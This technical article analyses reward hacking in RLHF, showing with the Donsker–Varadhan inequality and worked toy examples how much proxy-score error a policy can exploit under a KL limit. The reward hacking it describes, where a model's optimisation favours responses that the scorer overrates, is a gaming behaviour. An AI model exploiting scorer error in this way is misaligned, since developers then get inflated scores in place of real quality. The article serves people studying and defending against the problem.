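# When optimising a proxy reward under a KL limit exploits as much error as the limit allows

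## Proxy rewards, proxy error and the KL budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score rather than on example texts. A developer takes a model that already writes fluently, has it answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a summary is faithful to the article, and it is wrong for some answers. Enough optimisation will tend to favour answers whose scores are too high, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. The common safeguard is to limit how far the trained model may move from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This also limits how much of the score's error the trained model can exploit, though ordinary training may not come near that limit.

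### Responses and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. So for a fixed prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the model in this way and calls it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The reference policy, π0, is the model before optimisation, and π is the optimised policy.

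Each response y has a true reward V(y), which is how good it really is, and a proxy reward or score U(y), which is what the training process computes. Training uses a proxy mostly because measuring the true reward of every response would be too expensive. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled responses, but their largest human dataset held about 60,000 comparisons, in each of which a labeller picked the best of four texts. They fitted a reward model to those choices and used it to score everything else. Automatic measures are cheaper still, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, thought the standard one for summaries was too rough a guide to quality, so they also trained a reward model on human comparisons. More recently, the scorer is often another language model acting as a judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka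 and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of a drafted clinical note, where the true reward would be a physician's review.

The true reward V is an idealisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so even the people who set the standard did not apply it uniformly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that nobody ever observes the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this problem by building an artificial V. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels, so they could measure both the true and the proxy reward for any policy.

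### Proxy error and exploited error

The proxy error of a response is the amount by which the score overstates its true reward:

X(y) = U(y) − V(y).

The letters come from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The subtraction makes sense only if U and V share a scale. This has to be assumed, because a reward model's raw output has no natural unit or zero.

Write E0[X] for the mean of X over responses drawn from π0, and Eπ[X] for its mean over responses drawn from π. The exploited error of π is

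Eπ[X] − E0[X].

Subtracting the reference policy's mean error removes any constant error, which optimisation cannot exploit. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount may have a large error, but it still ranks responses correctly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same difference to separate errors present at the start from errors that optimisation has amplified.

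Since V = U − X for every response, and means add, it follows that

Eπ[V] − E0[V] = (Eπ[U] − E0[U]) − (Eπ[X] − E0[X]).

The gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the exploited error. This identity holds however π was trained. It also helps interpret the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true reward rises and then falls as proxy reward keeps increasing. While true reward is rising, proxy reward grows faster than exploited error. At the peak, the two grow at the same rate, so any small further gain in proxy reward comes entirely from exploited error.

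A small example by Wahi helps to fix these quantities. A prompt has five possible responses, and the numbers are invented:

| Response | Probability under π0 | True reward V | Proxy U | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The proxy is nearly accurate for the three common responses but much too high for the two rare ones. Under π0, the mean of V is 0.3085 and the mean of U is 0.3002, so the mean error is −0.0083 and the proxy is slightly too low on average.

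### KL divergence as a budget

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the mean, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with two possible responses, to which π0 gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and let π give each 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

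The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and infinite if π ever produces a response that π0 never would. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives 0.368 nats with the same numbers. A policy that always gives the rarer response has a divergence of log 10, or 2.303 nats, from π0.

Moving 1% of the probability onto a response that π0 produces once in a million times increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats. The increase is small because, for a fixed amount of probability moved, the divergence grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity.

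The KL budget, D, is the divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues describe KL as a resource that an optimiser uses up, but they warn that the amount used is a poor guide to its effect, since a behaviour change unrelated to reward can use a lot of KL while a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot. The budget limits how much the mean error can change, and the actual change depends on the direction in which the policy moves. Wahi illustrates this with three responses and a uniform reference policy, where the proxy overrates the second response by 1 and is right about the others. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL of 0.280 nats from the reference, and its mean error falls from 0.333 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267 has a KL of only 0.013 nats, yet its mean error rises to 0.4.

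Real training covers many prompts, so the KL divergence is averaged over them. The analysis is essentially the same, because each prompt and its response can be treated as a single outcome.

### The KL-regularised objective

In practice developers rarely impose the budget as a hard limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward and look for the policy that maximises

Eπ[U] − β KL(π‖π0),

where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Response by response, this amounts to replacing the score U(y) with U(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)). A response that π has made ten times as likely as it was under π0 loses 2.3β from its score, and one that π has made rarer gains a bonus.

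Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response, however odd. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust. Kwa and colleagues regard the second as the main purpose. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

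A penalty and a budget are two ways of posing much the same problem. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, sets them side by side, and the solutions have the same form: a smaller β lets the policy travel further, and for a given budget one looks for the β that uses it up. Ziegler and colleagues did this during training. Runs with the same β had ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they nudged β up or down by at most 2% at a time until the policy settled near a target KL. (Notation varies. Mroueh, and Dandapanthula and colleagues, write the penalty as KL divided by β, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

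The penalty is standard but not universal. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit it when a program can check the answers, to allow larger shifts in the policy. The policy still diverges from π0 in those cases, but nothing in the objective limits the divergence.

### Statistics under the reference policy

A few summary quantities describe how U, V and X behave over responses drawn from π0.

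- The mean is the probability-weighted average: E0[X] = Σ π0(y) X(y).
- The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation: Var(X) = E0[(X − E0[X])²].
- The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their means together: Cov(X, U) = E0[(X − E0[X])(U − E0[U])].
- The correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1: ρ = Cov(X, U) / √(Var(X) Var(U)).

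The symbol ρ always denotes the correlation of the error with the score. In the five-response example, the standard deviation of X is 0.126, ρ is 0.10, and the correlation of the proxy with the true reward is 0.93. A developer who checked this proxy against a few dozen responses from π0 would probably be satisfied with it.

One less familiar quantity remains, the log moment-generating function of the error:

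log E0[exp(λX)], for λ ≥ 0.

The function is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × error). For λ near 0, it is approximately λ times the mean error plus λ²/2 times the variance. As λ grows, the largest errors account for more of the average. In the example, the function is 0.001 at λ = 1 and 3.86 at λ = 10, where response e supplies 85% of the average inside the logarithm, although π0 gives that response only once in 200 times. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential, the function is infinite for every λ above zero. Mroueh subtracts the mean from the variable first, which changes the function only by λ times the mean.

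### Most error and lowest true reward

Wahi points out that, for a given KL budget, the policy with the most proxy error, the policy with the lowest true reward and the error that optimisation actually meets are "different objects". The first two are easy to confuse. The five responses show how much all three can differ. The last row below is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective with β = 0.05. Wahi computed its true reward, and the other figures follow from his numbers.

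| Policy | KL from π0 (nats) | Mean U | Mean V | Exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Always response a | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Always response e | 5.30 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.908 |
| Best for the objective, β = 0.05 | 2.66 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.534 |

The policy with the lowest true reward always gives response a, which is worthless and which the proxy correctly scores as worthless. This policy exploits almost no error, and optimising U would not lead to it. The policy that exploits the most error always gives response e, and its true reward is low but not the lowest. The last policy exploits more than half a point of error on a scale from zero to one, yet its true reward is 0.089 higher than the starting model's, so exploited error does not prove harm. Training on this proxy could have done better, since a heavier penalty would have stopped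 near a true reward of 0.666.

Exploited error is nonetheless the right thing to bound for a policy that comes from optimising U. The reference policy itself is always available to the optimiser, at a KL of zero, so the best policy for the regularised objective must satisfy Eπ[U] − βD ≥ E0[U]. Its proxy reward has therefore risen by at least βD. Put that into the identity for the gain in true reward, and

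E0[V] − Eπ[V] ≤ exploited error − βD.

The loss of true reward is at most the exploited error minus βD. Any upper bound on the exploited error is therefore also an upper bound on the loss, though the loss may be much smaller, or there may be none.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the mean error of any policy with a given KL budget. The policy that reaches this limit is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(λX), where X is the response's error, and the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. No developer trains towards that policy on purpose, because someone who knew X could subtract it from the score and train on V. But the optimum of the KL-regularised objective has the same form, with the score U in the exponent instead of X. The question is how much the two policies differ.

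## The policy that attains the bound

Take any policy π whose KL divergence from π0 is finite, and any number μ above zero. Applied to the proxy error, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is

Eπ[X] ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(μX)]) / μ.

The right side depends on π only through its divergence from the reference policy π0, and the other term describes how errors are distributed over responses from π0. The inequality holds for every μ, so we can choose the μ that gives the lowest bound. (Here μ is the strength of a tilt in the error, while λ is the strength of a tilt in the score.) We assume for now that the log moment-generating function is finite, since otherwise the right side is infinite and gives no useful bound.

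### Proof and slack

Write P_μ for the error tilt, the reference policy reweighted by exp(μX):

P_μ(y) = π0(y) exp(μX(y)) / E0[exp(μX)].

Taking logarithms,

log(P_μ(y)/π0(y)) = μX(y) − log E0[exp(μX)].

Now expand the divergence of π from the error tilt instead of from π0. For each response, log(π/P_μ) equals log(π/π0) minus log(P_μ/π0). Averaging over responses from π gives

KL(π‖P_μ) = KL(π‖π0) − μEπ[X] + log E0[exp(μX)].

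A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero. Moving μEπ[X] to the other side and dividing by μ gives the inequality. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025), a paper in pure probability, proves the general formula by the same expansion.

If one solves for the mean error without dropping any term, the result is an equality:

Eπ[X] = (KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(μX)] − KL(π‖P_μ)) / μ.

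The slack in the inequality is KL(π‖P_μ)/μ. This is zero only when π = P_μ, so for a given μ the error tilt P_μ is the only policy that attains the bound.

### A fixed KL budget

A training run has a budget D rather than a value of μ, so the next step is to choose μ to suit D. Write Λ(μ) for log E0[exp(μX)]. Differentiating once gives the mean error under the error tilt, Λ′(μ), and differentiating again gives the variance of the error under the error tilt, Λ″(μ). Setting π = P_μ in the equality above gives the KL that the tilt uses:

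KL(P_μ‖π0) = μΛ′(μ) − Λ(μ).

This is zero at μ = 0, and its derivative is μΛ″(μ), which is positive as long as errors vary at all. The divergence therefore rises steadily with μ, and for any D within reach exactly one μ uses it up. With that μ, every policy whose KL from π0 equals D satisfies

Eπ[X] = Λ′(μ) − KL(π‖P_μ)/μ.

The first term is the worst case, and the second is how far the policy falls short of it. A policy that leaves part of the budget unused falls short by a further (D − KL(π‖π0))/μ. So the error tilt is the only policy within the budget that reaches the worst case.

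The same μ also minimises the right side of the original inequality. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) show this graphically in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, a paper on financial risk. On a plot of Λ against μ, the tangent drawn from the point at height −D on the vertical axis touches the curve at the required μ, and its slope is the worst mean error.

As μ increases, the worst mean error Λ′ grows at the rate Λ″ and the divergence grows at the rate μΛ″, so a small increase in the budget raises the worst mean error by 1/μ per nat. Since μ grows with D, each further nat allows less extra error. The shortfall of a policy is its divergence from the error tilt multiplied by this marginal rate, 1/μ.

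A policy that nearly attains the worst case must be close to the error tilt. If π stays within the budget and its mean error is within ε of the worst case, the equality implies KL(π‖P_μ) ≤ με. If π instead exceeds the budget by up to γ nats, the limit becomes με + γ. Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, prove that near-worst-case distributions cluster in this way for a much wider class of divergences, even in some cases where no exact worst case exists.

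With many prompts, the same algebra applies to each one, and averaging over prompts replaces Λ with the average of the per-prompt functions. All prompts share a single μ, so the tilt uses more of the KL budget on prompts where errors vary widely and none on prompts where every response has the same error. Mroueh gives the matching solution for reward, with one multiplier for all prompts, set so that the average KL meets the budget.

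### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has four responses, each with probability 1/4 under π0, whose true rewards and errors (V, X) are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The mean true reward and the mean error are both 0.5. An error tilt of strength μ multiplies the weights of the two responses with X = 1 by exp(μ), so their combined probability becomes exp(μ)/(1 + exp(μ)).

Suppose the KL budget is 0.222 nats. The tilt that uses all of it has μ of about 1.52. It gives each erroneous response a probability of about 0.41 and each of the others about 0.09, which raises the mean error from 0.5 to 0.82. The mean true reward stays at 0.5 because the tilt does not depend on V, and V and X are independent under π0. The entire 0.32 increase in the mean score is therefore error.

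Other values of μ give valid but weaker limits on the mean error for the same budget, such as 0.842 at μ = 1 and 0.859 at μ = 3. At μ = 0.5 the limit is 1.006, which is uninformative because no response has an error above 1.

The table compares the error tilt with two other policies that have the same divergence from π0, 0.222 nats.

| Policy | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Mean X | Mean V | KL from the error tilt | Shortfall in mean X |
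|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tilt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise only (0,1) | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.564 | 0.145 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.168 | 0.11 |
| Tilt in true reward | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.486 | 0.32 |

In each row the shortfall is the KL from the error tilt divided by 1.52. The second policy puts most of its probability on the one response that is both worthless and overrated. It uses some of its budget to separate (0,1) from (1,1), which have the same error, so it exploits less error than it could have. Yet its true reward falls to 0.29, which is lower than the error tilt's. The third policy uses the whole budget to favour good responses over bad ones and exploits no error.

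By the clustering result, any policy within this budget whose mean error is within 0.01 of the worst case has a KL of at most 0.015 nats from the error tilt. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability the policy gives any response is then within 0.09 of the one in the first row.

### Budgets that no tilt can use up

When there is a largest possible error, a tilt can use only so much KL. As μ grows, the error tilt approaches the reference policy restricted to the responses with the largest error, and its divergence approaches

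−log π0(responses with the largest error).

For the four responses this is log 2, or 0.693 nats. With a larger budget, as Breuer and Csiszár show, the worst mean error is the largest error, and the restricted reference policy reaches it without using the whole budget. Increasing the budget further cannot raise the mean error, but it can allow other policies to reach the same maximum. From 1.386 nats upwards, a policy that always gives (0,1) and a policy that always gives (1,1) both have a mean error of 1, though the first has a true reward of 0 and the second a true reward of 1.

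In Wahi's five-response example, the threshold is log 200, or 5.30 nats, which is the divergence of the policy that always gives response e. The threshold can be far higher for long texts. If a single 200-token text has the largest error, and π0 gives each of its tokens a probability of one half, the threshold is 139 nats.

Unbounded errors create two further exceptions. In the milder one, Λ is finite up to some largest μ and has a finite slope there, as when the density of large errors falls like exp(−x)/x³. Above a certain budget, policies can then come arbitrarily close to the limit given by that largest μ, but none reaches it. They get close by starting from the tilt at that μ and moving a tiny probability onto enormous errors. Their divergence from that tilt stays close to zero, while their divergence from π0 rises with the mean error until the budget is used up. In the other exception,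 the heavy-tailed case, Λ is infinite for every positive μ, so any positive budget allows an arbitrarily large mean error.

### Where the result comes from

The inequality is named after Donsker and Varadhan (1975, *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I*). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) traces the result to one of their lemmas, and its dual form to Gibbs's variational principle in statistical physics. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits Kullback with the case of finitely many outcomes and Donsker and Varadhan with the general case. A language model with a cap on response length has finitely many possible responses, so the finite case is enough.

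The inequality can be rearranged as KL(π‖π0) ≥ μEπ[X] − Λ(μ), so a policy with a high mean error must diverge from π0 by at least this amount. Kullback (1954) derived a lower bound on the divergence in *Certain Inequalities in Information Theory and the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, and obtained a classical limit on the precision of statistical estimates as a special case.

The related problem of finding the policy nearest to π0 with a given mean error has the same solution. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, credits the general theorem to Kullback and Khairat and derives it from an identity between divergences. If π has the same mean error as P_μ, then

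KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖P_μ) + KL(P_μ‖π0).

Csiszár compares this to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in the role of squared distance. Among policies with the same mean error, the error tilt is the nearest to π0, and any other policy's KL from π0 is larger by its KL from the tilt. The second policy in the table reached a mean error of 0.71 with 0.222 nats, whereas an error tilt would have needed only 0.090.

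More recent work tends to state the equality and derive the inequality from it. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, obtains the equality as a special case of an identity that allows several reference distributions. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the equality with an explicit slack term, for reference weights that need not sum to one.

In finance, the error tilt has a close counterpart that analysts can compute. Breuer and Csiszár start from an estimated distribution of market conditions, which may be wrong, and ask how low a portfolio's expected profit could be under any distribution within a given KL of the estimate. The minimum occurs when the estimate is tilted exponentially towards low profits, with a negative sign in the exponent. Actuaries call such tilts Esscher transforms. Breuer and Csiszár apply the method to bank stress tests in *Systematic stress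 tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (2013). They object that handpicked scenarios may leave out dangerous cases or include very implausible ones, and searching all distributions within the KL limit addresses both problems.

### Knowing the error

The financial analyst knows the portfolio's value in every market condition but is unsure how likely each condition is. A developer training a language model can sample from π0 and compute the probability of any response, but does not know the proxy reward's error on that response.

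This matters less for calculating the limit than for reaching it. Calculating the limit requires only Λ, which depends on how often errors of each size occur under π0, not on which responses have them. A developer could estimate Λ by having experts grade a sample of responses, but a few rare, very large errors may dominate the average inside the logarithm, and a modest sample may contain none of them.

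If the developer knows only that every error lies between a and b, a cruder limit is available. Hoeffding's inequality, which Alquier uses throughout his tutorial, gives Λ(μ) ≤ μE0[X] + μ²(b − a)²/8. Substituting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and choosing the best μ, which is √(8D)/(b − a), gives

exploited error ≤ (b − a)√(D/2).

For the four responses at 0.222 nats, this limit is 0.333 and the true worst case is 0.320. From 2 nats upwards the limit is useless, because exploited error cannot exceed b − a. Mroueh derives the same square-root formula for bounded rewards using a different inequality.

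PAC-Bayes theory, the tutorial's subject, deals with a parallel problem. It concerns how much worse predictors may do on new data when they were chosen for their performance on a dataset. Predictors correspond to responses, and a distribution fixed before seeing the data corresponds to π0. The error is the amount by which a predictor's performance on the dataset exceeds its performance on new data. Nobody knows that error for each predictor either, but a bound on its exponential average is enough to limit how much worse the chosen predictors do on new data.

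Building the error tilt requires the value of X for each response whose probability is to change, and the score alone does not determine X. Of the four responses, (1,0) and (0,1) both have a score of 1. The error tilt gives (1,0) a probability of 0.09 and (0,1) a probability of 0.41, but a tilt in the score, which is the target of KL-regularised training, must give them equal probability.

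## How far the proxy's optimum is from the worst case

The equality behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for any function of the response, so we can put the score U in place of the error X. Write π_λ for the proxy tilt, the reference policy reweighted by exp(λU):

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / E0[exp(λU)].

With λ = 1/β, the equality rearranges to

Eπ[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log E0[exp(U/β)] − β KL(π‖π_λ).

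The left side is the objective of KL-regularised training. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_λ. The proxy tilt is therefore the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL from π_λ. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove the result this way. Like them, we assume that training reaches the optimum, though real training only approximates it.

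The same algebra gives the exact gain in proxy reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that

E_λ[U] − E0[U] = β (KL(π_λ‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_λ)),

where E_λ is the mean under π_λ. To see this, note that log(π_λ/π0) is λU minus a constant, and the constant cancels when we add the divergences in the two directions. We already knew that the proxy reward rises by at least βD. The surplus turns out to be β times the reverse divergence, so true reward falls only if the exploited error exceeds the whole right side.

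### The attained share

The attained share compares the proxy tilt π_λ with the worst case at the same KL budget. Let D be the KL divergence of π_λ from π0, and let P_μ be the error tilt with the same divergence from π0. The attained share is the exploited error of π_λ divided by that of P_μ. If D is larger than the divergence of any error tilt, the denominator is the largest exploited error possible within a KL budget of D. The share is 1 in the worst case, 0 if optimisation leaves the mean error unchanged, and negative if optimisation reduces it.

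The four equally likely responses, labelled by their true reward and error (V, X), have proxy scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. A proxy tilt with λ = 1 multiplies their weights by 1, e, e and e². This uses 0.222 nats of KL, the same budget we gave the error tilt earlier.

| Policy | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Mean X | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tilt, λ = 1 | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
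| Error tilt, μ = 1.52 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.820 | 0.500 |

The proxy tilt exploits 0.231 of a possible 0.320, so the attained share is 0.72. The shortfall of 0.089 is the proxy tilt's KL from the error tilt, 0.135 nats, divided by μ.

### When the two tilts coincide

The proxy tilt and an error tilt are the same policy when their exponents differ only by a constant, since normalising removes constants. This means λU = μX + constant for every response that π0 can produce. Substituting U = V + X and solving for V gives

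V = aX + b, with a = μ/λ − 1.

So the proxy tilt of strength λ is the error tilt of strength λ(1 + a). When X varies, this tilt is the worst case only if its strength λ(1 + a) is positive, which requires a > −1.

The condition does not involve λ, so if the two tilts coincide at one strength, they coincide at every strength, and the attained share is 1 for every budget the tilt can use. A single response off the line breaks the exact match, but the share may remain close to 1 if that response stays rare.

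The slope a determines what happens to true reward. Since U = (1 + a)X + b, we can write V in terms of U. In the table, b = 0.

| a | V in terms of U | Mean error as λ grows | Mean true reward as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V = U/2 | Rises as fast as possible | Rises |
| 0 | V = 0 | Rises as fast as possible | Constant |
| −1/2 | V = −U | Rises as fast as possible | Falls |
| −1 | U = 0, whatever V is | Constant | Constant |
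| −2 | V = 2U | Falls as fast as possible | Rises |

("As fast as possible" means that no policy with the same KL from π0 changes the mean error by more in that direction.)

In the first row, the proxy ranks every response correctly but doubles the differences in true reward between them. Optimising it exploits as much error as the KL limit allows, yet true reward still rises. The tilted policy also achieves the highest true reward possible under that limit, because a tilt in U is here also a tilt in V. The same holds for any a above 0, and the proxy exaggerates the differences less as a grows.

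Between −1 and 0, raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, so the remedy would be to optimise against the proxy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's outputs at the time of use, allows negative tilt strengths for proxies that may be badly misaligned.

Below −1, the score overrates bad responses and underrates good ones but still ranks them correctly. The proxy tilt is then an error tilt of negative strength, so it has the lowest mean error possible at its KL.

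### Exploited error along the path

When V is not a straight-line function of X, the share depends on how far the optimisation has gone. Consider how the mean of any function f of the response changes as λ increases. The logarithm of π_λ(y) changes at the rate U(y) − E_λ[U], so

dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[f × (U − E_λ[U])] = Cov_λ(f, U),

where the subscript means that the covariance is over responses from the current tilt. Putting X, V and U in place of f gives three rates:

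- exploited error grows at Cov_λ(X, U);
- mean true reward grows at Cov_λ(V, U);
- mean score grows at Var_λ(U).

The divergence from π0 grows at λ Var_λ(U), by the same calculation as for the error tilt.

Two recent papers use these rates. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025, a working paper) derives them for the proxy reward, the true reward and the gap between the two. It tilts the distribution of prompts instead of responses, but the calculus is the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that draw several responses and choose among them by score. One such method picks a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. For this method, the paper locates the peak of true reward by finding where the covariance between true reward and the score is zero.

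#### Small budgets

For small λ, the covariances are close to their values under π0. The exploited error is then about λ Cov0(X, U), and the divergence is about λ² Var0(U)/2. Eliminating λ gives

exploited error ≈ ρ √(2D Var0(X)).

The same calculation for the error tilt, with X in place of U, gives √(2D Var0(X)). The ratio of the earlier result to this one is ρ, the correlation between error and score, so the attained share tends to ρ as the KL limit shrinks to zero. If ρ is negative, the first steps of optimisation reduce the error.

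The correlation also determines how far apart the two policies are. Dandapanthula and colleagues write the KL between two tilts as a weighted integral, along the path from one tilt to the other, of the variance of the difference between their exponents. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, use the version for weak tilts, in which the KL is about half that variance under π0. Here the exponents are λU and μX. When both tilts use D nats, each exponent has a variance of about 2D, and their covariance is about 2Dρ. Half the variance of the difference is therefore

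KL(π_λ‖P_μ) ≈ 2(1 − ρ)D.

If ρ = 1, the two policies agree to this order. If ρ = 0, the proxy tilt is about twice as far from the error tilt, in KL, as it is from the reference policy. For the four responses, ρ is 0.71 and the formula gives 0.130 nats, while the true value is 0.135. The attained share is 0.72, which is close to ρ.

#### Larger budgets

A correlation measured on the reference policy describes the responses that π0 usually gives. As λ grows, the tilt moves probability to high-scoring responses, which may have been too rare to affect the original correlation much. This happens in Wahi's five-response example, where the two rare, overrated responses also have the highest scores. The following figures come from his probabilities and scores.

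| λ | KL (nats) | Exploited error | Largest possible at that KL | Attained share | Correlation of X with U under the current tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.309 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.248 | 0.454 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 0.534 | 0.613 | 0.87 | 0.995 |

At λ = 20, responses c, d and e have nearly all the probability, and among them error rises almost linearly with the score. If a developer had measured a correlation of 0.10 on the reference policy and assumed it would hold, the small-budget formula would have given an exploited error of 0.03 at 2.66 nats, which is far too low.

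True reward in this example peaks near λ = 6, where Cov_λ(X, U) equals Var_λ(U).

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows true reward to change direction at most once along such a path, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This seems to require that the average true reward at each score also changes direction at most once as the score increases. For example, suppose the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 with true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and π0 gives a response with score u a probability proportional to exp(−3u²). As λ increases from 0 to 6, 12 and 18, the mean true reward goes from 0.05 to 0.91, 0.09 and 0.95, changing direction twice.

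The attained share can change even when the correlation is constant. For the four responses, the correlation of X with U is 0.71 under every proxy tilt, yet the share rises from 0.71 at tiny budgets to 0.91 at λ = 3. At that point the proxy tilt has used 1.00 nats, while an error tilt can use at most 0.693. The worst case has therefore stopped growing, but the error under the proxy tilt is still rising towards it.

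#### An exact formula at any strength

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that avoids following the path. Applied to the error, it is

E_λ[X] − E0[X] = Cov0(X, exp(λU)/E0[exp(λU)]).

The second quantity in the covariance is π_λ(y)/π0(y), the factor by which the tilt multiplies each response's probability. The covariance is taken under the reference policy π0, so a developer could estimate the exploited error before any training by sampling responses from π0 and measuring their scores and true rewards.

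Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the corresponding estimate for the gain in proxy reward on a summarisation task and a safety task. It usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, but more slowly when β was small. Estimating exploited error also requires the true reward of each sample. As with estimates of Λ, the samples may not include the rare responses that matter most. In the five-response example, the tilt at λ = 20 gives response e one time in three, but a sample of 100 responses from π0 has about a 61% chance of not including e at all.

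### Error that the score cannot separate

In *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, the proxy tilt appears as a statement about odds:

π_λ(y₁)/π_λ(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) × exp(λ(U(y₁) − U(y₂))).

If two responses have the same score, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay as they were under π0. The average error among responses with a given score therefore does not change either. Call this average m(u) = E0[X | U = u]. Then

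E_λ[X] − E0[X] = E_λ[m(U)] − E0[m(U)].

The same holds for any policy that multiplies the probabilities in π0 by a function, exponential or not, of the score alone. Such a policy can exploit only m(U), the average error at each score, because the rest of the error, X − m(U), averages to zero at every score under both π0 and the reweighted policy.

This gives a tighter bound for score-only policies, because we can apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to m(U) instead of X, and averaging within each score cannot raise the log moment-generating function. The exponential tilt in m(U) attains this bound. If m is the same at every score, no score-only policy can exploit any error, however large the individual errors are.

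Among responses with the same proxy score U, any variation in the error X = U − V is also variation in the true reward V. A policy that reweights by score alone can neither exploit this variation in error nor use the matching variation in true reward. Sargood and colleagues study the second limitation by combining several cheap rewards into one prediction of an expensive reward. They show that the prediction's mean squared error cannot fall below the average variance of the expensive reward among outputs with the same cheap scores. Lowering this minimum requires more informative cheap rewards.

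The error–score correlation combines two separate effects. Since Cov0(X, U) = Cov0(m(U), U),

ρ = (standard deviation of m(U) / standard deviation of X) × (correlation of m(U) with U).

The first factor measures how much of the error varies with the score at all. The second measures how closely the average error follows a rising straight line in the score. In our two examples, different factors bring ρ below 1:

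- For the four responses, m(u) = u/2. The average error is exactly linear in the score, so the second factor is 1, and the first is 0.71. The proxy tilt is then also a tilt in m(U), so it exploits as much error as any score-only policy could with 0.222 nats.
- In Wahi's example, every response has a different score, so m(U) is the error itself and the first factor is 1. The second is 0.10. A policy that knew how error varied with the score could reach the worst case by reweighting on the score alone, but the proxy tilt always favours higher scores, including those of responses b and c, which the proxy underrates.

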